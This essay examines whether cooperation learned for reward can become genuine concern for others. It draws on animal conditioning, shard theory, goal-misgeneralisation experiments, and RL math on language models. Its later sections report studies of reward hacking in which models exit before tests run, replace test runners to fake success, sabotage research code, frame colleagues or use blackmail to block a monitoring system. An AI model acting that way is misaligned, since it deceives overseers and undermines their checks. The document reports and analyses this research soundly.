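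Byrnes thinks such rules don't outlast their usefulness. Driving a car was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him as a child, but he started driving without a second thought once he was old enough. He also dropped his childhood bedtime, hobbies and religious practices. He accepts that a childhood habit can survive if the adult compares it with the alternatives and still prefers it, or if no alternative ever occurs to them. The second case can't explain kindness, he says, because everybody has thought of being selfish.

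The driving example is weaker than it looks. Adults tell children that driving is forbidden until a certain age, so a child who starts driving at that age is still following the rule, whereas the rule against hitting people is taught without an age limit.

Byrnes's other examples avoid this problem. It is nearly always a good idea to wear shoes that fit, to use a bookmark and to sleep in the bed instead of on the floor, but nobody regards these as moral rules. If a book is too fragile for a bookmark, its reader does without one and feels no guilt. So usefulness alone doesn't turn a rule into a principle. Byrnes thinks approval reward, which makes people take pride in following social norms, is also needed.

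Barnett replied that he had never meant that people moralise every useful habit. He suggested that they internalise conduct as moral if others teach it to them as moral. Adults teach children that punching someone is morally wrong, but not that shredding banknotes is. His best guess is that societies teach some things as morals and not others because of trust. People are more willing to leave their belongings with someone who thinks stealing is wrong than with someone who merely thinks it unprofitable. Conduct should therefore become moral when it affects people's own interests and helps them to earn trust.

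### Whether Barnett's reply depends on a social drive

Moral teaching can change what a learner values only if something in the learner responds to it. A planner that hears "stealing is wrong" learns something about the speaker, which helps it predict who will punish theft but gives it no reason to dislike theft that nobody will discover. Byrnes explains the human response to moral teaching with approval reward, and Barnett says that his own hypothesis ties in with Byrnes's innate drive to follow norms. If that drive makes the teaching work, the human reward function does encode something social, and Barnett's account describes what the drive attaches to.

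The argument from trust doesn't remove the need for such a drive. Suppose an honest trader earns 1 from each deal. A pretender, who cheats whenever it is safe, earns 1.5, but with probability d the other side sees through it beforehand and refuses to deal, so it earns nothing. The pretender averages 1.5(1 − d), so honesty earns more when people spot over a third of pretenders. But this shows only that sincerity would be profitable. A planner that works this out has a reason to look sincere, and to become sincere if it can, but nothing in ordinary reward learning changes its values for it. Evolution could have done so by making people care about honesty, and Barnett does call his explanation "perhaps evolutionary".

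Barnett's reply may not require an innate drive. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* suggests that children first value approval as a means to other things and then come to value it for itself. A baby's comfort depends closely on its carers' moods. Contented carers bring food, warmth and touch, and upset ones may make loud, unpleasant noises. The child picks up these correlations through general-purpose learning and so comes to value approval. On this account, a reward function with no term for approval could produce a desire for approval, which could in turn make moral teaching effective.

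The paper offers this as a possible history, and its main argument would work equally well if the desire for approval were innate. The proposal also has to explain why a desire that the child learned from meals and warmth would last through decades of adulthood. Adults buy their own food, so a friend's approval predicts meals and warmth much less reliably for them.

### Conditioned reinforcement

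Experiments on animals show that a means can become an end, at least for a while. In conditioned reinforcement, a neutral signal that has repeatedly come before a reward becomes rewarding itself. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reviews the evidence and highlights a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then put them off the sugar water by making them ill, but the rats still pressed a new lever that produced only the cue.

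This resembles the earlier case of the overtrained rat that kept pressing for water it no longer wanted, but habit can't explain it as easily because the lever was new. The rats learned to press it to get something that had once been only a sign of food. If the same thing happened with helping, a learner that had come to value its partner's good fortune would look for new ways to bring it about, whereas a learner acting from habit would only repeat the old ones.

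The link with the original reward may be weaker for cues further along a chain of associations. In an experiment by Rescorla, rats learned that a light predicted food and then that a tone predicted the light. After the experimenters made the food unattractive, the rats stopped reacting to the light but still reacted to the tone. Rescorla measured the rats' reactions, not whether they would work to hear the tone, so the result is only suggestive about motives.

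Rigoli thinks brains may do this to save effort. Planning every choice through to its final consequences is as hopeless as calculating a whole game of chess, and a person who values money for itself doesn't have to work out what each coin will eventually buy. He has also proposed that a signal becomes more valuable if it predicts reward in many different settings. Kindness would be a strong candidate for gaining value this way if Zarncke is right about how widely it brings reward. So far, Rigoli's proposal has only circumstantial support.

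Acquired rewards also fade. An animal that keeps getting the signal without the food eventually stops working for the signal, which psychologists call extinction. The signal may keep some value, because an animal that has stopped reacting to a signal in one cage sometimes reacts again in another. Nobody has established whether the same is true of signals that animals work to obtain. Rigoli notes that people tend to form their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them. This may be because acquired rewards are harder to change later in life, or because adults continue to receive approval for the values they grew up with.

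Going from valuing a light or a tone to valuing something like generosity is a large step. Rigoli suggests that people might generalise from particular cases. Someone who has learned to value attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents may conclude that they value tradition, and then pursue it in new situations. He describes this as speculation that still needs testing.

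### What happens when the favours stop

In the earlier helping example, helping a partner that returns the help 80% of the time is worth −0.1 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the partner then permanently stops returning help, each act of helping brings a reward of −0.1.

A planner that foresees this stops at once. A habit learner with a learning rate of 0.1 moves a tenth of the way from its old estimate to −0.1 each time it helps. After n unrewarded acts, its estimate is:

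V = −0.1 + 0.36 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimate is 0.11 after five acts and 0.03 after ten. It first falls below zero after thirteen, and the learner stops. By then it has lost 1.3 in total.

Suppose the learner has acquired a reward in the way Parkinson's rats did. Seeing its partner do well used to come before favours worth 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 on average, so seeing this is now worth 0.36 to the learner, which looks no further ahead. Helping is again worth 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.26. Rigoli gives the standard Rescorla–Wagner rule for how such values change, and it has the same form as the habit learner's update. Once the favours stop, the 0.36 shrinks by a tenth with each act of help and falls below the cost of helping after thirteen acts. The learner's concern therefore lasts no longer than the habit did, although it may find new ways to help its partner in the meantime.

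| Learner | Unrewarded acts of help before it stops |
|---|---|
| Planner that foresees the change | 0 |
| Habit learner, learning rate 0.1 | 13 |
| Acquired reward for the partner's welfare, learning rate 0.1 | 13 |
| Habit learner, learning rate 0.01 | 128 |
| Any learner whose values no longer change | Never stops |

A learner that doesn't tell its partners apart can go on helping for much longer. Suppose it has four partners, three of whom repay 80% of the time and one who never does. The average chance of repayment is 60%, and helping is worth 0.17 on average, so the learner will help all four indefinitely, including the one who never repays. This is close to the general policy of kindness that Barnett needs, one that covers people who can't repay it. But a learner that kept a separate estimate for each partner would stop helping the fourth, and Byrnes thinks adults easily make such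 distinctions.

Mathematically, a learner that helps others as a means to reward can come to value helping as an end, but that value lasts only if something protects it. The protection might be that the learner stops learning, that it cannot distinguish the cases where helping is rewarded from those where it isn't, or that it keeps an internal reward for helping that doesn't weaken when favours aren't returned.

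### Reward as something that shapes motives

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that in most training methods, the training program uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the action, without the learner seeing the reward and wanting more of it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens computations about rubbish and bins, and the robot may never form any idea of reward.

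In the earlier orchard case, a well-fed short agent chases birds away from the tall agent's fruit. The tall agent might drop a fruit for it because of a computation that amounts to "it is hungry, so feed it" or "feed it, so that it will chase the birds". Both lead to the same action and the same reward, and training strengthens whichever one was active. A motive that concerns only the short agent's hunger could therefore develop from a selfish reward, though Turner's argument doesn't show that it would. The argument also fits MuZero less well than some other learners, because MuZero's forecasts of reward directly affect what it does.

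Quintin Pope and Turner developed the idea into shard theory in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. A baby that tastes sugar when it drinks juice learns to reach for juice it can see. As its world model improves, the same shard can lead it to favour plans for getting juice from the next room. An adult has many shards, which compete and combine.

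A shard that influences plans can also influence what the learner experiences next, which can keep the shard from being unlearned. Someone who cares about their friends and foresees that a certain job would make them callous has a reason to turn the job down. This could protect a learned concern for others from extinction, but only partly, because a learner that acts on its concern goes unrewarded each time it helps, as in Byrnes's comparison between caring and avoiding drugs.

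Several experiments from the same period showed that learners can come to pursue something other than what earned them reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right. The problem became much less common when they placed the coin elsewhere in as few as about 2% of the training levels.

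The same year, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Goal Misgeneralization* an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. It learned to do so by following an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, although it could observe its losses.

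Here a social behaviour that had earned reward continued after it stopped earning it, as Barnett's account requires. But the agents were no longer learning when the researchers tested them, so they belong in the last row of the table. Their behaviour may also have been habit, and they had acquired it by an accident of training. An agent that learns among cooperative partners might come to value their welfare, but it might equally come to value staying close to them or copying them.

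In 2023, Turner and colleagues examined the inner workings of one of Langosco's agents, a network that had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly steer the agent by changing them. This fits the idea that a network can hold several goals that depend on the situation, though this agent's goals are much simpler than human values.

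Another later result bears on Barnett's suggestion about moral teaching. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on programming tasks where cheating could earn reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as trying to sabotage research code. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider bad behaviour mostly disappeared. The effect of the same rewarded conduct on the model's character therefore depended on how people had described it. But a language model already has human moral concepts from its training text, so the result doesn't show that a learner without them would respond to moral framing.

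### A learner that keeps its caregiver's rewards

The most direct model of internalisation comes from Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner in *Value Internalization*. They wanted to explain why children keep the values their caregivers taught them after the caregivers have gone. Their answer is a second network, the internal social reward model, which learns to predict the caregiver's rewards and replaces them when the caregiver is away. The learner's total reward at each step is:

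U = Rₑ + P · Rₛ + (1 − P) · Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the internal model's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent.

In the basic task, the learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three randomly placed obstacles and tries to reach a green square. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, and the only positive reward is the 0.4 that the caregiver gives when the learner arrives. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. The ordinary learner described earlier then lost the skill, since moving now only reduced its reward, but the learner with the internal model kept performing as well as one whose caregiver had stayed.

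The internal model also helped with harder tasks. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners on grids with one obstacle, then gave them grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. Learners that kept training with internal rewards did better than copies that had stopped learning, and about as well as learners that still received the caregiver's real rewards. The internal model generalises more easily than the policy because it only has to recognise a good outcome, while the policy has to find a route to it.

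When the internal model had only a twelfth of the usual training data, internalisation failed. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward went up, but the learner reached the green square less and less often because it was moving in loops that exploited errors in the internal model. A learner that had internalised kindness this badly might feel increasingly satisfied with itself even as it helped others less.

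In the experiment most relevant to caring, a boulder blocked another player's way to its goal, and only the learner could move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player reached the goal. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left. The ordinary learner then stopped helping, but the learner with the internal model kept clearing the way, even in grids it had never seen, although it gained nothing from the environment by doing so.

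It therefore passes the first half of the persistence test. The experiment didn't include the second half, in which helping is still possible but no longer benefits the other. If the green player stopped wanting to reach the green square, an internal model that had learned to reward the player's arrival there would presumably still reward sending it there. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner raise the related problem that if the caregiver had praised the learner for moving the boulder, the learner would have come to value moving boulders.

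The model gives less support than its name suggests to the view that rewarded cooperation becomes valued for itself. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume from the start that the learner is socially motivated, because the caregiver's approval counts directly towards its reward. In the boulder task, that approval also depends on how well the green player does. The learner therefore internalises a reward that already encoded concern for the green player, and selfish reward never turns into concern.

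The concern also lasts only because the learner treats a caregiver who is absent differently from one who stays but stops rewarding help. In the first case, P is 0 and the internal reward takes over. In the second, P would remain 1, Rₛ would be 0, and the learner would stop helping, as the ordinary learner did. A partner who is still around but no longer returns favours is like the second caregiver.

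## The view that motives can be taken from human examples

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner began with no inclination to help anyone and needed a caregiver to teach it. A large language model, by contrast, learns to predict a vast amount of human writing before it receives any reward, and much of that writing describes or performs acts of kindness.

### How predicting text produces helpful behaviour

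Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in human-written text. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation.

Suppose that the text contains many scenes in which a hungry stranger asks for food, and that the other character shares in 90% of them. A model that predicts sharing with probability q has an average penalty of

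−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.9. To produce text, the program picks tokens according to these same probabilities. When the model writes a character who meets a hungry stranger, that character shares 90% of the time, although nobody has rewarded the model for sharing.

Byrnes says in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that humans and animals can't learn by turning predictions directly into behaviour. A person who predicts what a friend will say is predicting sounds, but speaking requires commands to the throat muscles, and nothing converts the predicted sounds directly into those commands. A language model needs no such conversion because its prediction is already its output.

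The model also learns from the other 10% of scenes, and from the liars and murderers in fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that the training text includes a great deal about AI, from stories to technical papers about scheming machines, and suggests that tendencies learned this early may be hard to overwrite. Developers then use further training, often called character training, to make the model respond as a helpful and honest assistant by default.

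None of this settles whether a learner that starts blank could come to care about others. The prediction penalty has no term for anyone's welfare, but the text the model learns to predict comes from people, many of whom cared about one another. If Byrnes is right about social drives, that concern came from their own reward functions, so a language model can acquire caring behaviour without a social drive only because its examples come from people who have one.

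A kind answer from a model that has finished training is also weak evidence about its motives, because the model's habits no longer change, even when they reduce its reward. A more informative test is to train the model further on a reward that ignores other people and see whether it stays kind.

### Following an expert because it pays

People also copy one another, and Byrnes distinguishes two reasons for it. If I already want an apple and see you take one from a cupboard, I may go to the same cupboard. But if I take up skateboarding because the people I admire do it, their example has given me a new desire. He traces the second kind of copying to human social instincts.

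A team at DeepMind produced the first kind in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Their agent, like Shah and colleagues', had to visit coloured spheres in an order that only an expert knew. It earned 1 point for each correct sphere and lost 1 for a mistake. The agent's reward depended only on its own score, though an additional training target made its network track the expert's position.

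The team measured how much the agent relied on the expert with the formula

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores when the expert was present throughout, absent throughout, or present for only the first half. The formula gives 0.75 for an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing, 1 for one that also remembers the route after the expert leaves, and 0 for one that doesn't need the expert.

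In a small, flat world, the agent first learned to follow, and CT rose to 0.75. It then learned to remember the route, and CT approached 1. Finally, it learned to find the correct order by trial and error, and CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. When the team made the worlds larger as training went on, the expert stayed useful and CT stayed above 0.7.

The agent therefore copied the expert as long as copying raised its score. Shah and colleagues' agent had stopped learning, so it could not adjust and kept following a misleading partner. Neither experiment gave the agent a reason to adopt the expert's aims. If the expert had stopped to feed a hungry bystander, an agent that learned this way would have had no reason to do the same unless the detour helped it find the spheres.

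A language model's imitation fits neither of Byrnes's categories. In its first stage of training, the model learns to reproduce human habits without having a goal that copying people could serve and without needing to admire anyone.

### What reward training changes

After the imitation stage, developers usually train the model with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a learned rater of answers or from an automatic check, such as whether the model's code passes a set of tests. A common objective also penalises the model for moving far from where it started:

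J(π) = average r(x) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a response, r(x) is its reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. KL, as in the formula for MuZero's search, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the best model under this objective has a simple form, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes as

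π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof. If we solve this equation for r(x) and put the result into the objective, J becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

If every reward is zero, exp(r/β) and Z are both 1, so the best model is the starting model. Any other constant reward has the same effect, because exp(r/β) cancels with Z. When reward was zero, MuZero's exploration noise drew it towards random play, but here the penalty draws the language model back to its original behaviour, so it keeps any kind dispositions it began with.

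With other rewards, training reweights the responses the model already gives. If one response gets d more reward than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(d/β). If both get the same reward, their relative odds don't change, even if one is kind and the other cruel. So a reward that ignores other people's welfare makes kind responses less likely relative to unkind ones only where kindness lowers the reward.

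Take the earlier case in which helping costs the helper 0.1, and suppose that the model starts out helping 90% of the time.

| Penalty weight β | Helps, if helping costs nothing | Helps, if helping costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.04% |

A planner would stop helping in the last column immediately. The language model stops only if the penalty is weak compared with the cost. A rare bad habit can become common through the same arithmetic. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) fine-tuned language models on data that included examples of cheating. The models learned to cheat even when only 1% of the examples involved it, and later reinforcement learning made the cheating more frequent and spread it to other kinds of task.

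The penalty offers less protection in practice than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Developers may also train a model in several rounds, measuring the penalty in each round from the model the previous round produced. After k rounds with the same reward, the best model is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(k·r(x)/β), which is equivalent to dividing β by k. If β is 1 and helping lowers the reward by 0.1, the model helps half the time after 22 rounds, but only 6% of the time after 50.

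The formula also assumes that training can adjust each response independently. A real network uses the same weights for everything it does, so rewarding one kind of behaviour can change another that was never part of the training.

### Whether learning dilutes imitated kindness

Byrnes thinks that a language model's kindness would disappear if the model kept learning for long enough, a view he set out in June 2026 in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*. The post compares the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to turn against people unless someone makes a technical breakthrough, with those of the many language model researchers who think this is avoidable. Byrnes thinks both sides have good reasons, because people who consider superintelligence carefully should expect it to be ruthless, while those who study current language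 models carefully can reasonably conclude that existing methods are adequate for them.

He complains that researchers who expect language models to keep making discoveries rarely explain how the models would tell good new ideas from bad ones. He argues, as in his sealed-box example, that the models would need an objective to keep errors from building up, and that enough training on it would dilute the niceness they learned from human text. The calculation with repeated rounds gives the same result if kindness sometimes lowers reward and nothing else in the training supports it.

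#### Could a model imitate discovery itself?

People make discoveries without becoming ruthless, so one commenter under Byrnes's earlier post asked whether a model could imitate the human process of discovery and keep human restraint. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the change from one to the other. If the model read the diaries of a thousand students, it would learn category theory and the mistakes students usually make, but he doesn't think it would learn how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet.

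The commenter suggested that good notes might make up for this. Byrnes answered by imagining a series of competent people, a century before linear algebra existed, who each work for one hour and leave notes for the next. He thinks they would never invent linear algebra, however many of them there were, because learning the existing concepts well enough to add new ones takes more than an hour. So he expects that any model making open-ended discoveries would need constant changes to its weights, until nearly all its training data came from its own discoveries.

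Byrnes argues persuasively that new learning is needed. But the argument depends on a claim about what imitation can't teach, which he supports with thought experiments rather than measurements.

#### Continuing the character training

Another commenter thought it more than 50% likely that careful character training, both at the start and throughout later learning, would keep such a system nice. The commenter agreed that the weights would have to change, but did not accept that the new training would consist almost entirely of rewards for success, because developers could reserve part of it for character training.

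The share needed may be modest. Suppose that in ordinary training a kind act earns 0.1 less than the alternative, and in character training it earns 1 more. If a fraction f of the training is character training, kindness gains ground on average when

f × 1 > (1 − f) × 0.1

which is true when f is above about 9%. If a kind act cost 1 in ordinary training, f would have to exceed 50%. Dilution is therefore not inevitable merely because learning continues, as long as the share of character training doesn't shrink towards zero.

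Byrnes's objection to rewarding visible kindness applies here too. He expects the motive "be helpful" to turn into "come across as helpful". If he is right, continued character training would preserve kind behaviour where raters might see it, but not the motive behind it.

The commenter also argued that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and that this often reinforces those values. A system might do the same by checking its conduct against its character and noticing when success at a smaller goal had harmed what it cared about. Byrnes's worry about accumulating errors applies here too, since a drifting system might approve of its own drift. But the objection is weaker if self-checking is combined with outside judgement.

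*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested a small version of this dispute by training simple networks on conduct learned from humans, then moving them to an environment that rewarded only completing the task. With one learning rate, the probability that a network would violate the learned conduct rose from below 0.007 to 0.999. At all four learning rates tested, it passed 0.99 within five encounters with each situation.

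Networks that kept training on their full earlier experience behaved differently. In one comparison, such a network ended with a violation probability of about 0.12, close to the 0.13 that the experimenters' theory predicted for what it had learned from humans. In another, the probability never exceeded 0.0001. This evidence supports both Byrnes's claim that a reward for success alone can quickly erase imitated conduct and his critics' claim that continued training can preserve it. However, these networks are far simpler than language models and had no broader character through which to interpret the new rewards.

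#### What Byrnes concedes about language models

In the comments under his June post, Byrnes lists ways to reduce the problem in the near future. Companies could stop using tasks that accidentally reward cheating. They could also limit how much task training a model gets, or follow it with a stage in which conscientious experts spend hours judging each answer. He says that more powerful language models built with methods like today's "might or might not" become badly misaligned, and that he has no strong opinion about which.

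Byrnes's prediction of ruthlessness therefore applies to learning that goes far beyond human data, which he doubts language models will ever achieve. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues for optimism on the grounds that AI systems have remained "really nice and somewhat naive" as developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning. That would be good evidence about the methods companies have used so far, but it doesn't test Byrnes's prediction, because those models still learned much of what they know from human text.

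### When learning to cheat changes the rest of the model's behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a language model's character. They fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, deceived people and said that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training used examples instead of rewards, so the models were not pursuing a reward for cruelty.

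A model that has learned human habits by imitation may have learned them in groups. In human writing, people who secretly sabotage a customer's code tend to be bad in other ways, so training a model to do one bad thing may make it behave more like the kind of person who does other bad things too. Later work supports this by finding features inside such models that correspond to misaligned "personas" and control the effect.

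#### Anthropic's experiment

In the November 2025 Anthropic study mentioned earlier for its findings on moral framing, MacDiarmid and colleagues produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for passing tests on real programming tasks that Anthropic uses in training. The reward did not include anyone's welfare, and the tests had loopholes. For example, a program could exit before the tests ran, or return an object that would register as equal to any correct answer. Researchers call exploiting such loopholes reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming.

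The researchers taught the model about the loopholes, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it beforehand on artificial documents about them. Once it had learned to cheat, it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, the permission to cheat described earlier.

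But *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites the same study as finding that later fine-tuning repaired the model's behaviour only in chat-like settings. A model that behaves well in conversation may still behave badly when it acts on its own, so good behaviour in a chat is weak evidence of good motives.

Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat, is the most informative remedy because it reduces the harm even though the model goes on cheating. This suggests that the harm comes from what the cheating implies about the model's character, since permission should make no difference if rewarded cheating simply reduced concern for others.

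#### Attempts to repeat it

Researchers outside Anthropic have tried to reproduce the result on models with public weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). In one of their test scenarios, an AI that helps to trade shares learns that its program will expand if one more human manager breaks the rules. The AI can invent a violation and frame a colleague.

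This scenario resembles a persistence test because the AI gains by harming someone. The most misaligned models that had read about the loopholes in their instructions gave misaligned responses 4% to 27% of the time, and one model that had learned about the loopholes from documents did so 65% of the time. The averages over all the tests were much lower, at 4% to 6.4% for the models that had read instructions and at most 12.8% for those that had learned from documents, so the models that cheated were not uniformly hostile.

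Golechha and colleagues also compared training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0) and with one (β = 0.02). With the penalty, one model more often cheated while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. It also showed less misalignment beyond cheating. The penalty may have kept the model's written reasoning close to the original while the reward changed its answers. If so, written reasoning would be a poor guide to the model's motives.

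In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems. They had changed the tests so that correct solutions failed and cheating earned reward. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague and whether it would use blackmail to block a new monitoring system.

The score rose once the models began to cheat, reaching between 0.25 and 0.36 in individual runs. When the instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still cheated, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, but in a comment on their results they agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude anything.

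Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model a permanent belief that cheating is harmless. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were even higher, between 0.37 and 0.55.

The documents changed what the model said about cheating without breaking the link between cheating and bad character. Other documents, which linked cheating to a particular style of moral reasoning, did affect what later training produced. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations more easily than they can override old ones. A model may therefore describe an attitude sincerely, as far as any questioning can establish, even though that attitude doesn't govern how later rewards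 change the model.

#### Cheating without wider misconduct

Yudelson and Ivanov got a very different result when they trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a wide range of programming tasks with loopholes and let the models find the loopholes themselves. Both came to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and it sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

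Kimi's scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests of wider misconduct stayed near zero, except on the test about disrupting a monitor, which Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then told the model in its instructions that cheating was evil and forbidden, hoping to strengthen any link between cheating and bad character. Cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but the wider misconduct still didn't appear.

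Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks instead of a new character or a general desire for reward. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried one trick and gave up. This counts against the idea that a language model turns into a ruthless reward-seeker as soon as ruthlessness is rewarded, although the training may have been too short or too narrow to produce one. Both models developed emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples, so they are capable of it.

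| Experiment | How the models learned about loopholes | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Instructions or documents | Across all the tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Instructions, documents or both | In some models and tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Instructions, with or without documents | Increased, but not with inoculation prompting |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Discovery during training | Almost none |

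The table suggests that reading about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait of bad characters, while discovering tricks one at a time would not. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this possible, but they note that the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so there could be another explanation. A commenter said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning had failed and were never published. If so, the published experiments make it look more common than it is.

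Models also differ in how readily they extend cheating to new loopholes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some loopholes and testing them on others. GPT-OSS models exploited the new loopholes more often whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so more often only when asked.

### Whether ordinary task rewards wear kindness away

Rewards for cheating are an unusual case. Most task rewards are given for competent work and have nothing to do with kindness, so under the penalised objective they should leave kindness unchanged. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared the two situations in models that had already had character training. One group was then rewarded for complying, under certain conditions, with requests they would normally refuse. Another group had standard reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

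The experimenters measured how often each model took a harmful action when a scenario allowed it. The rate rose under the reward that opposed the model's character. After ordinary programming training, the rate was 7% for models given only a set of rules and 3% for models also given the values behind the rules. Neither rate was higher than before that training, which is the closest of the experiments here to a test of whether a reward that ignores others reduces concern for them.

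Other dispositions did change. The character training had also given the models a preference for certain cheeses and a pro-American outlook. After reinforcement learning on harmless requests, which opposed neither, the models still showed the cheese preference 90% to 99.7% of the time, but the pro-American preference fell to between 18.8% and 89%, depending on the version of the training. So a disposition can fade even when no reward opposes it, which contradicts the simple formula. Nobody yet knows how to predict which dispositions will last.

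*Alignment midtraining for animals* cites work by Ji and colleagues, which found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned from the human text a model is first trained on is far more robust. If this holds for kindness, habits that a model picked up from ordinary human writing should outlast those that developers added afterwards.

Some developers have tried to get the benefits of both by adding documents about good values between the two stages, a method called alignment midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews the results so far. In one experiment, documents about an AI's guiding principles improved its behaviour in new situations, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. In another, a team at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason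 at length, and that the method brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

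## Evidence from multi-agent experiments: does learned cooperation last when it stops paying?

Language models begin reward training with habits copied from people, so their kindness is poor evidence of what reward alone can produce. Researchers have trained many learners that start without such habits, in games where each one earns reward only for itself. These learners sometimes come to cooperate, but few of the experiments checked whether they would continue once cooperating no longer earned them more reward.

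### Why selfish players can cooperate

The standard game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate in a round, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of

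3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Chance of another round | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Neither total includes anything the partner receives. The threat alone sustains cooperation, and it is credible because defecting is the best reply to someone who will always defect. The threat fails if both players know which round is the last. A defection in the last round can't be punished later, so both players defect then. Defecting in the round before therefore loses them no future cooperation, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

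The calculation shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that learners will reach it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that the endless game has infinitely many equilibria, including one in which both players always defect.

### Selfish learners in sequential social dilemmas

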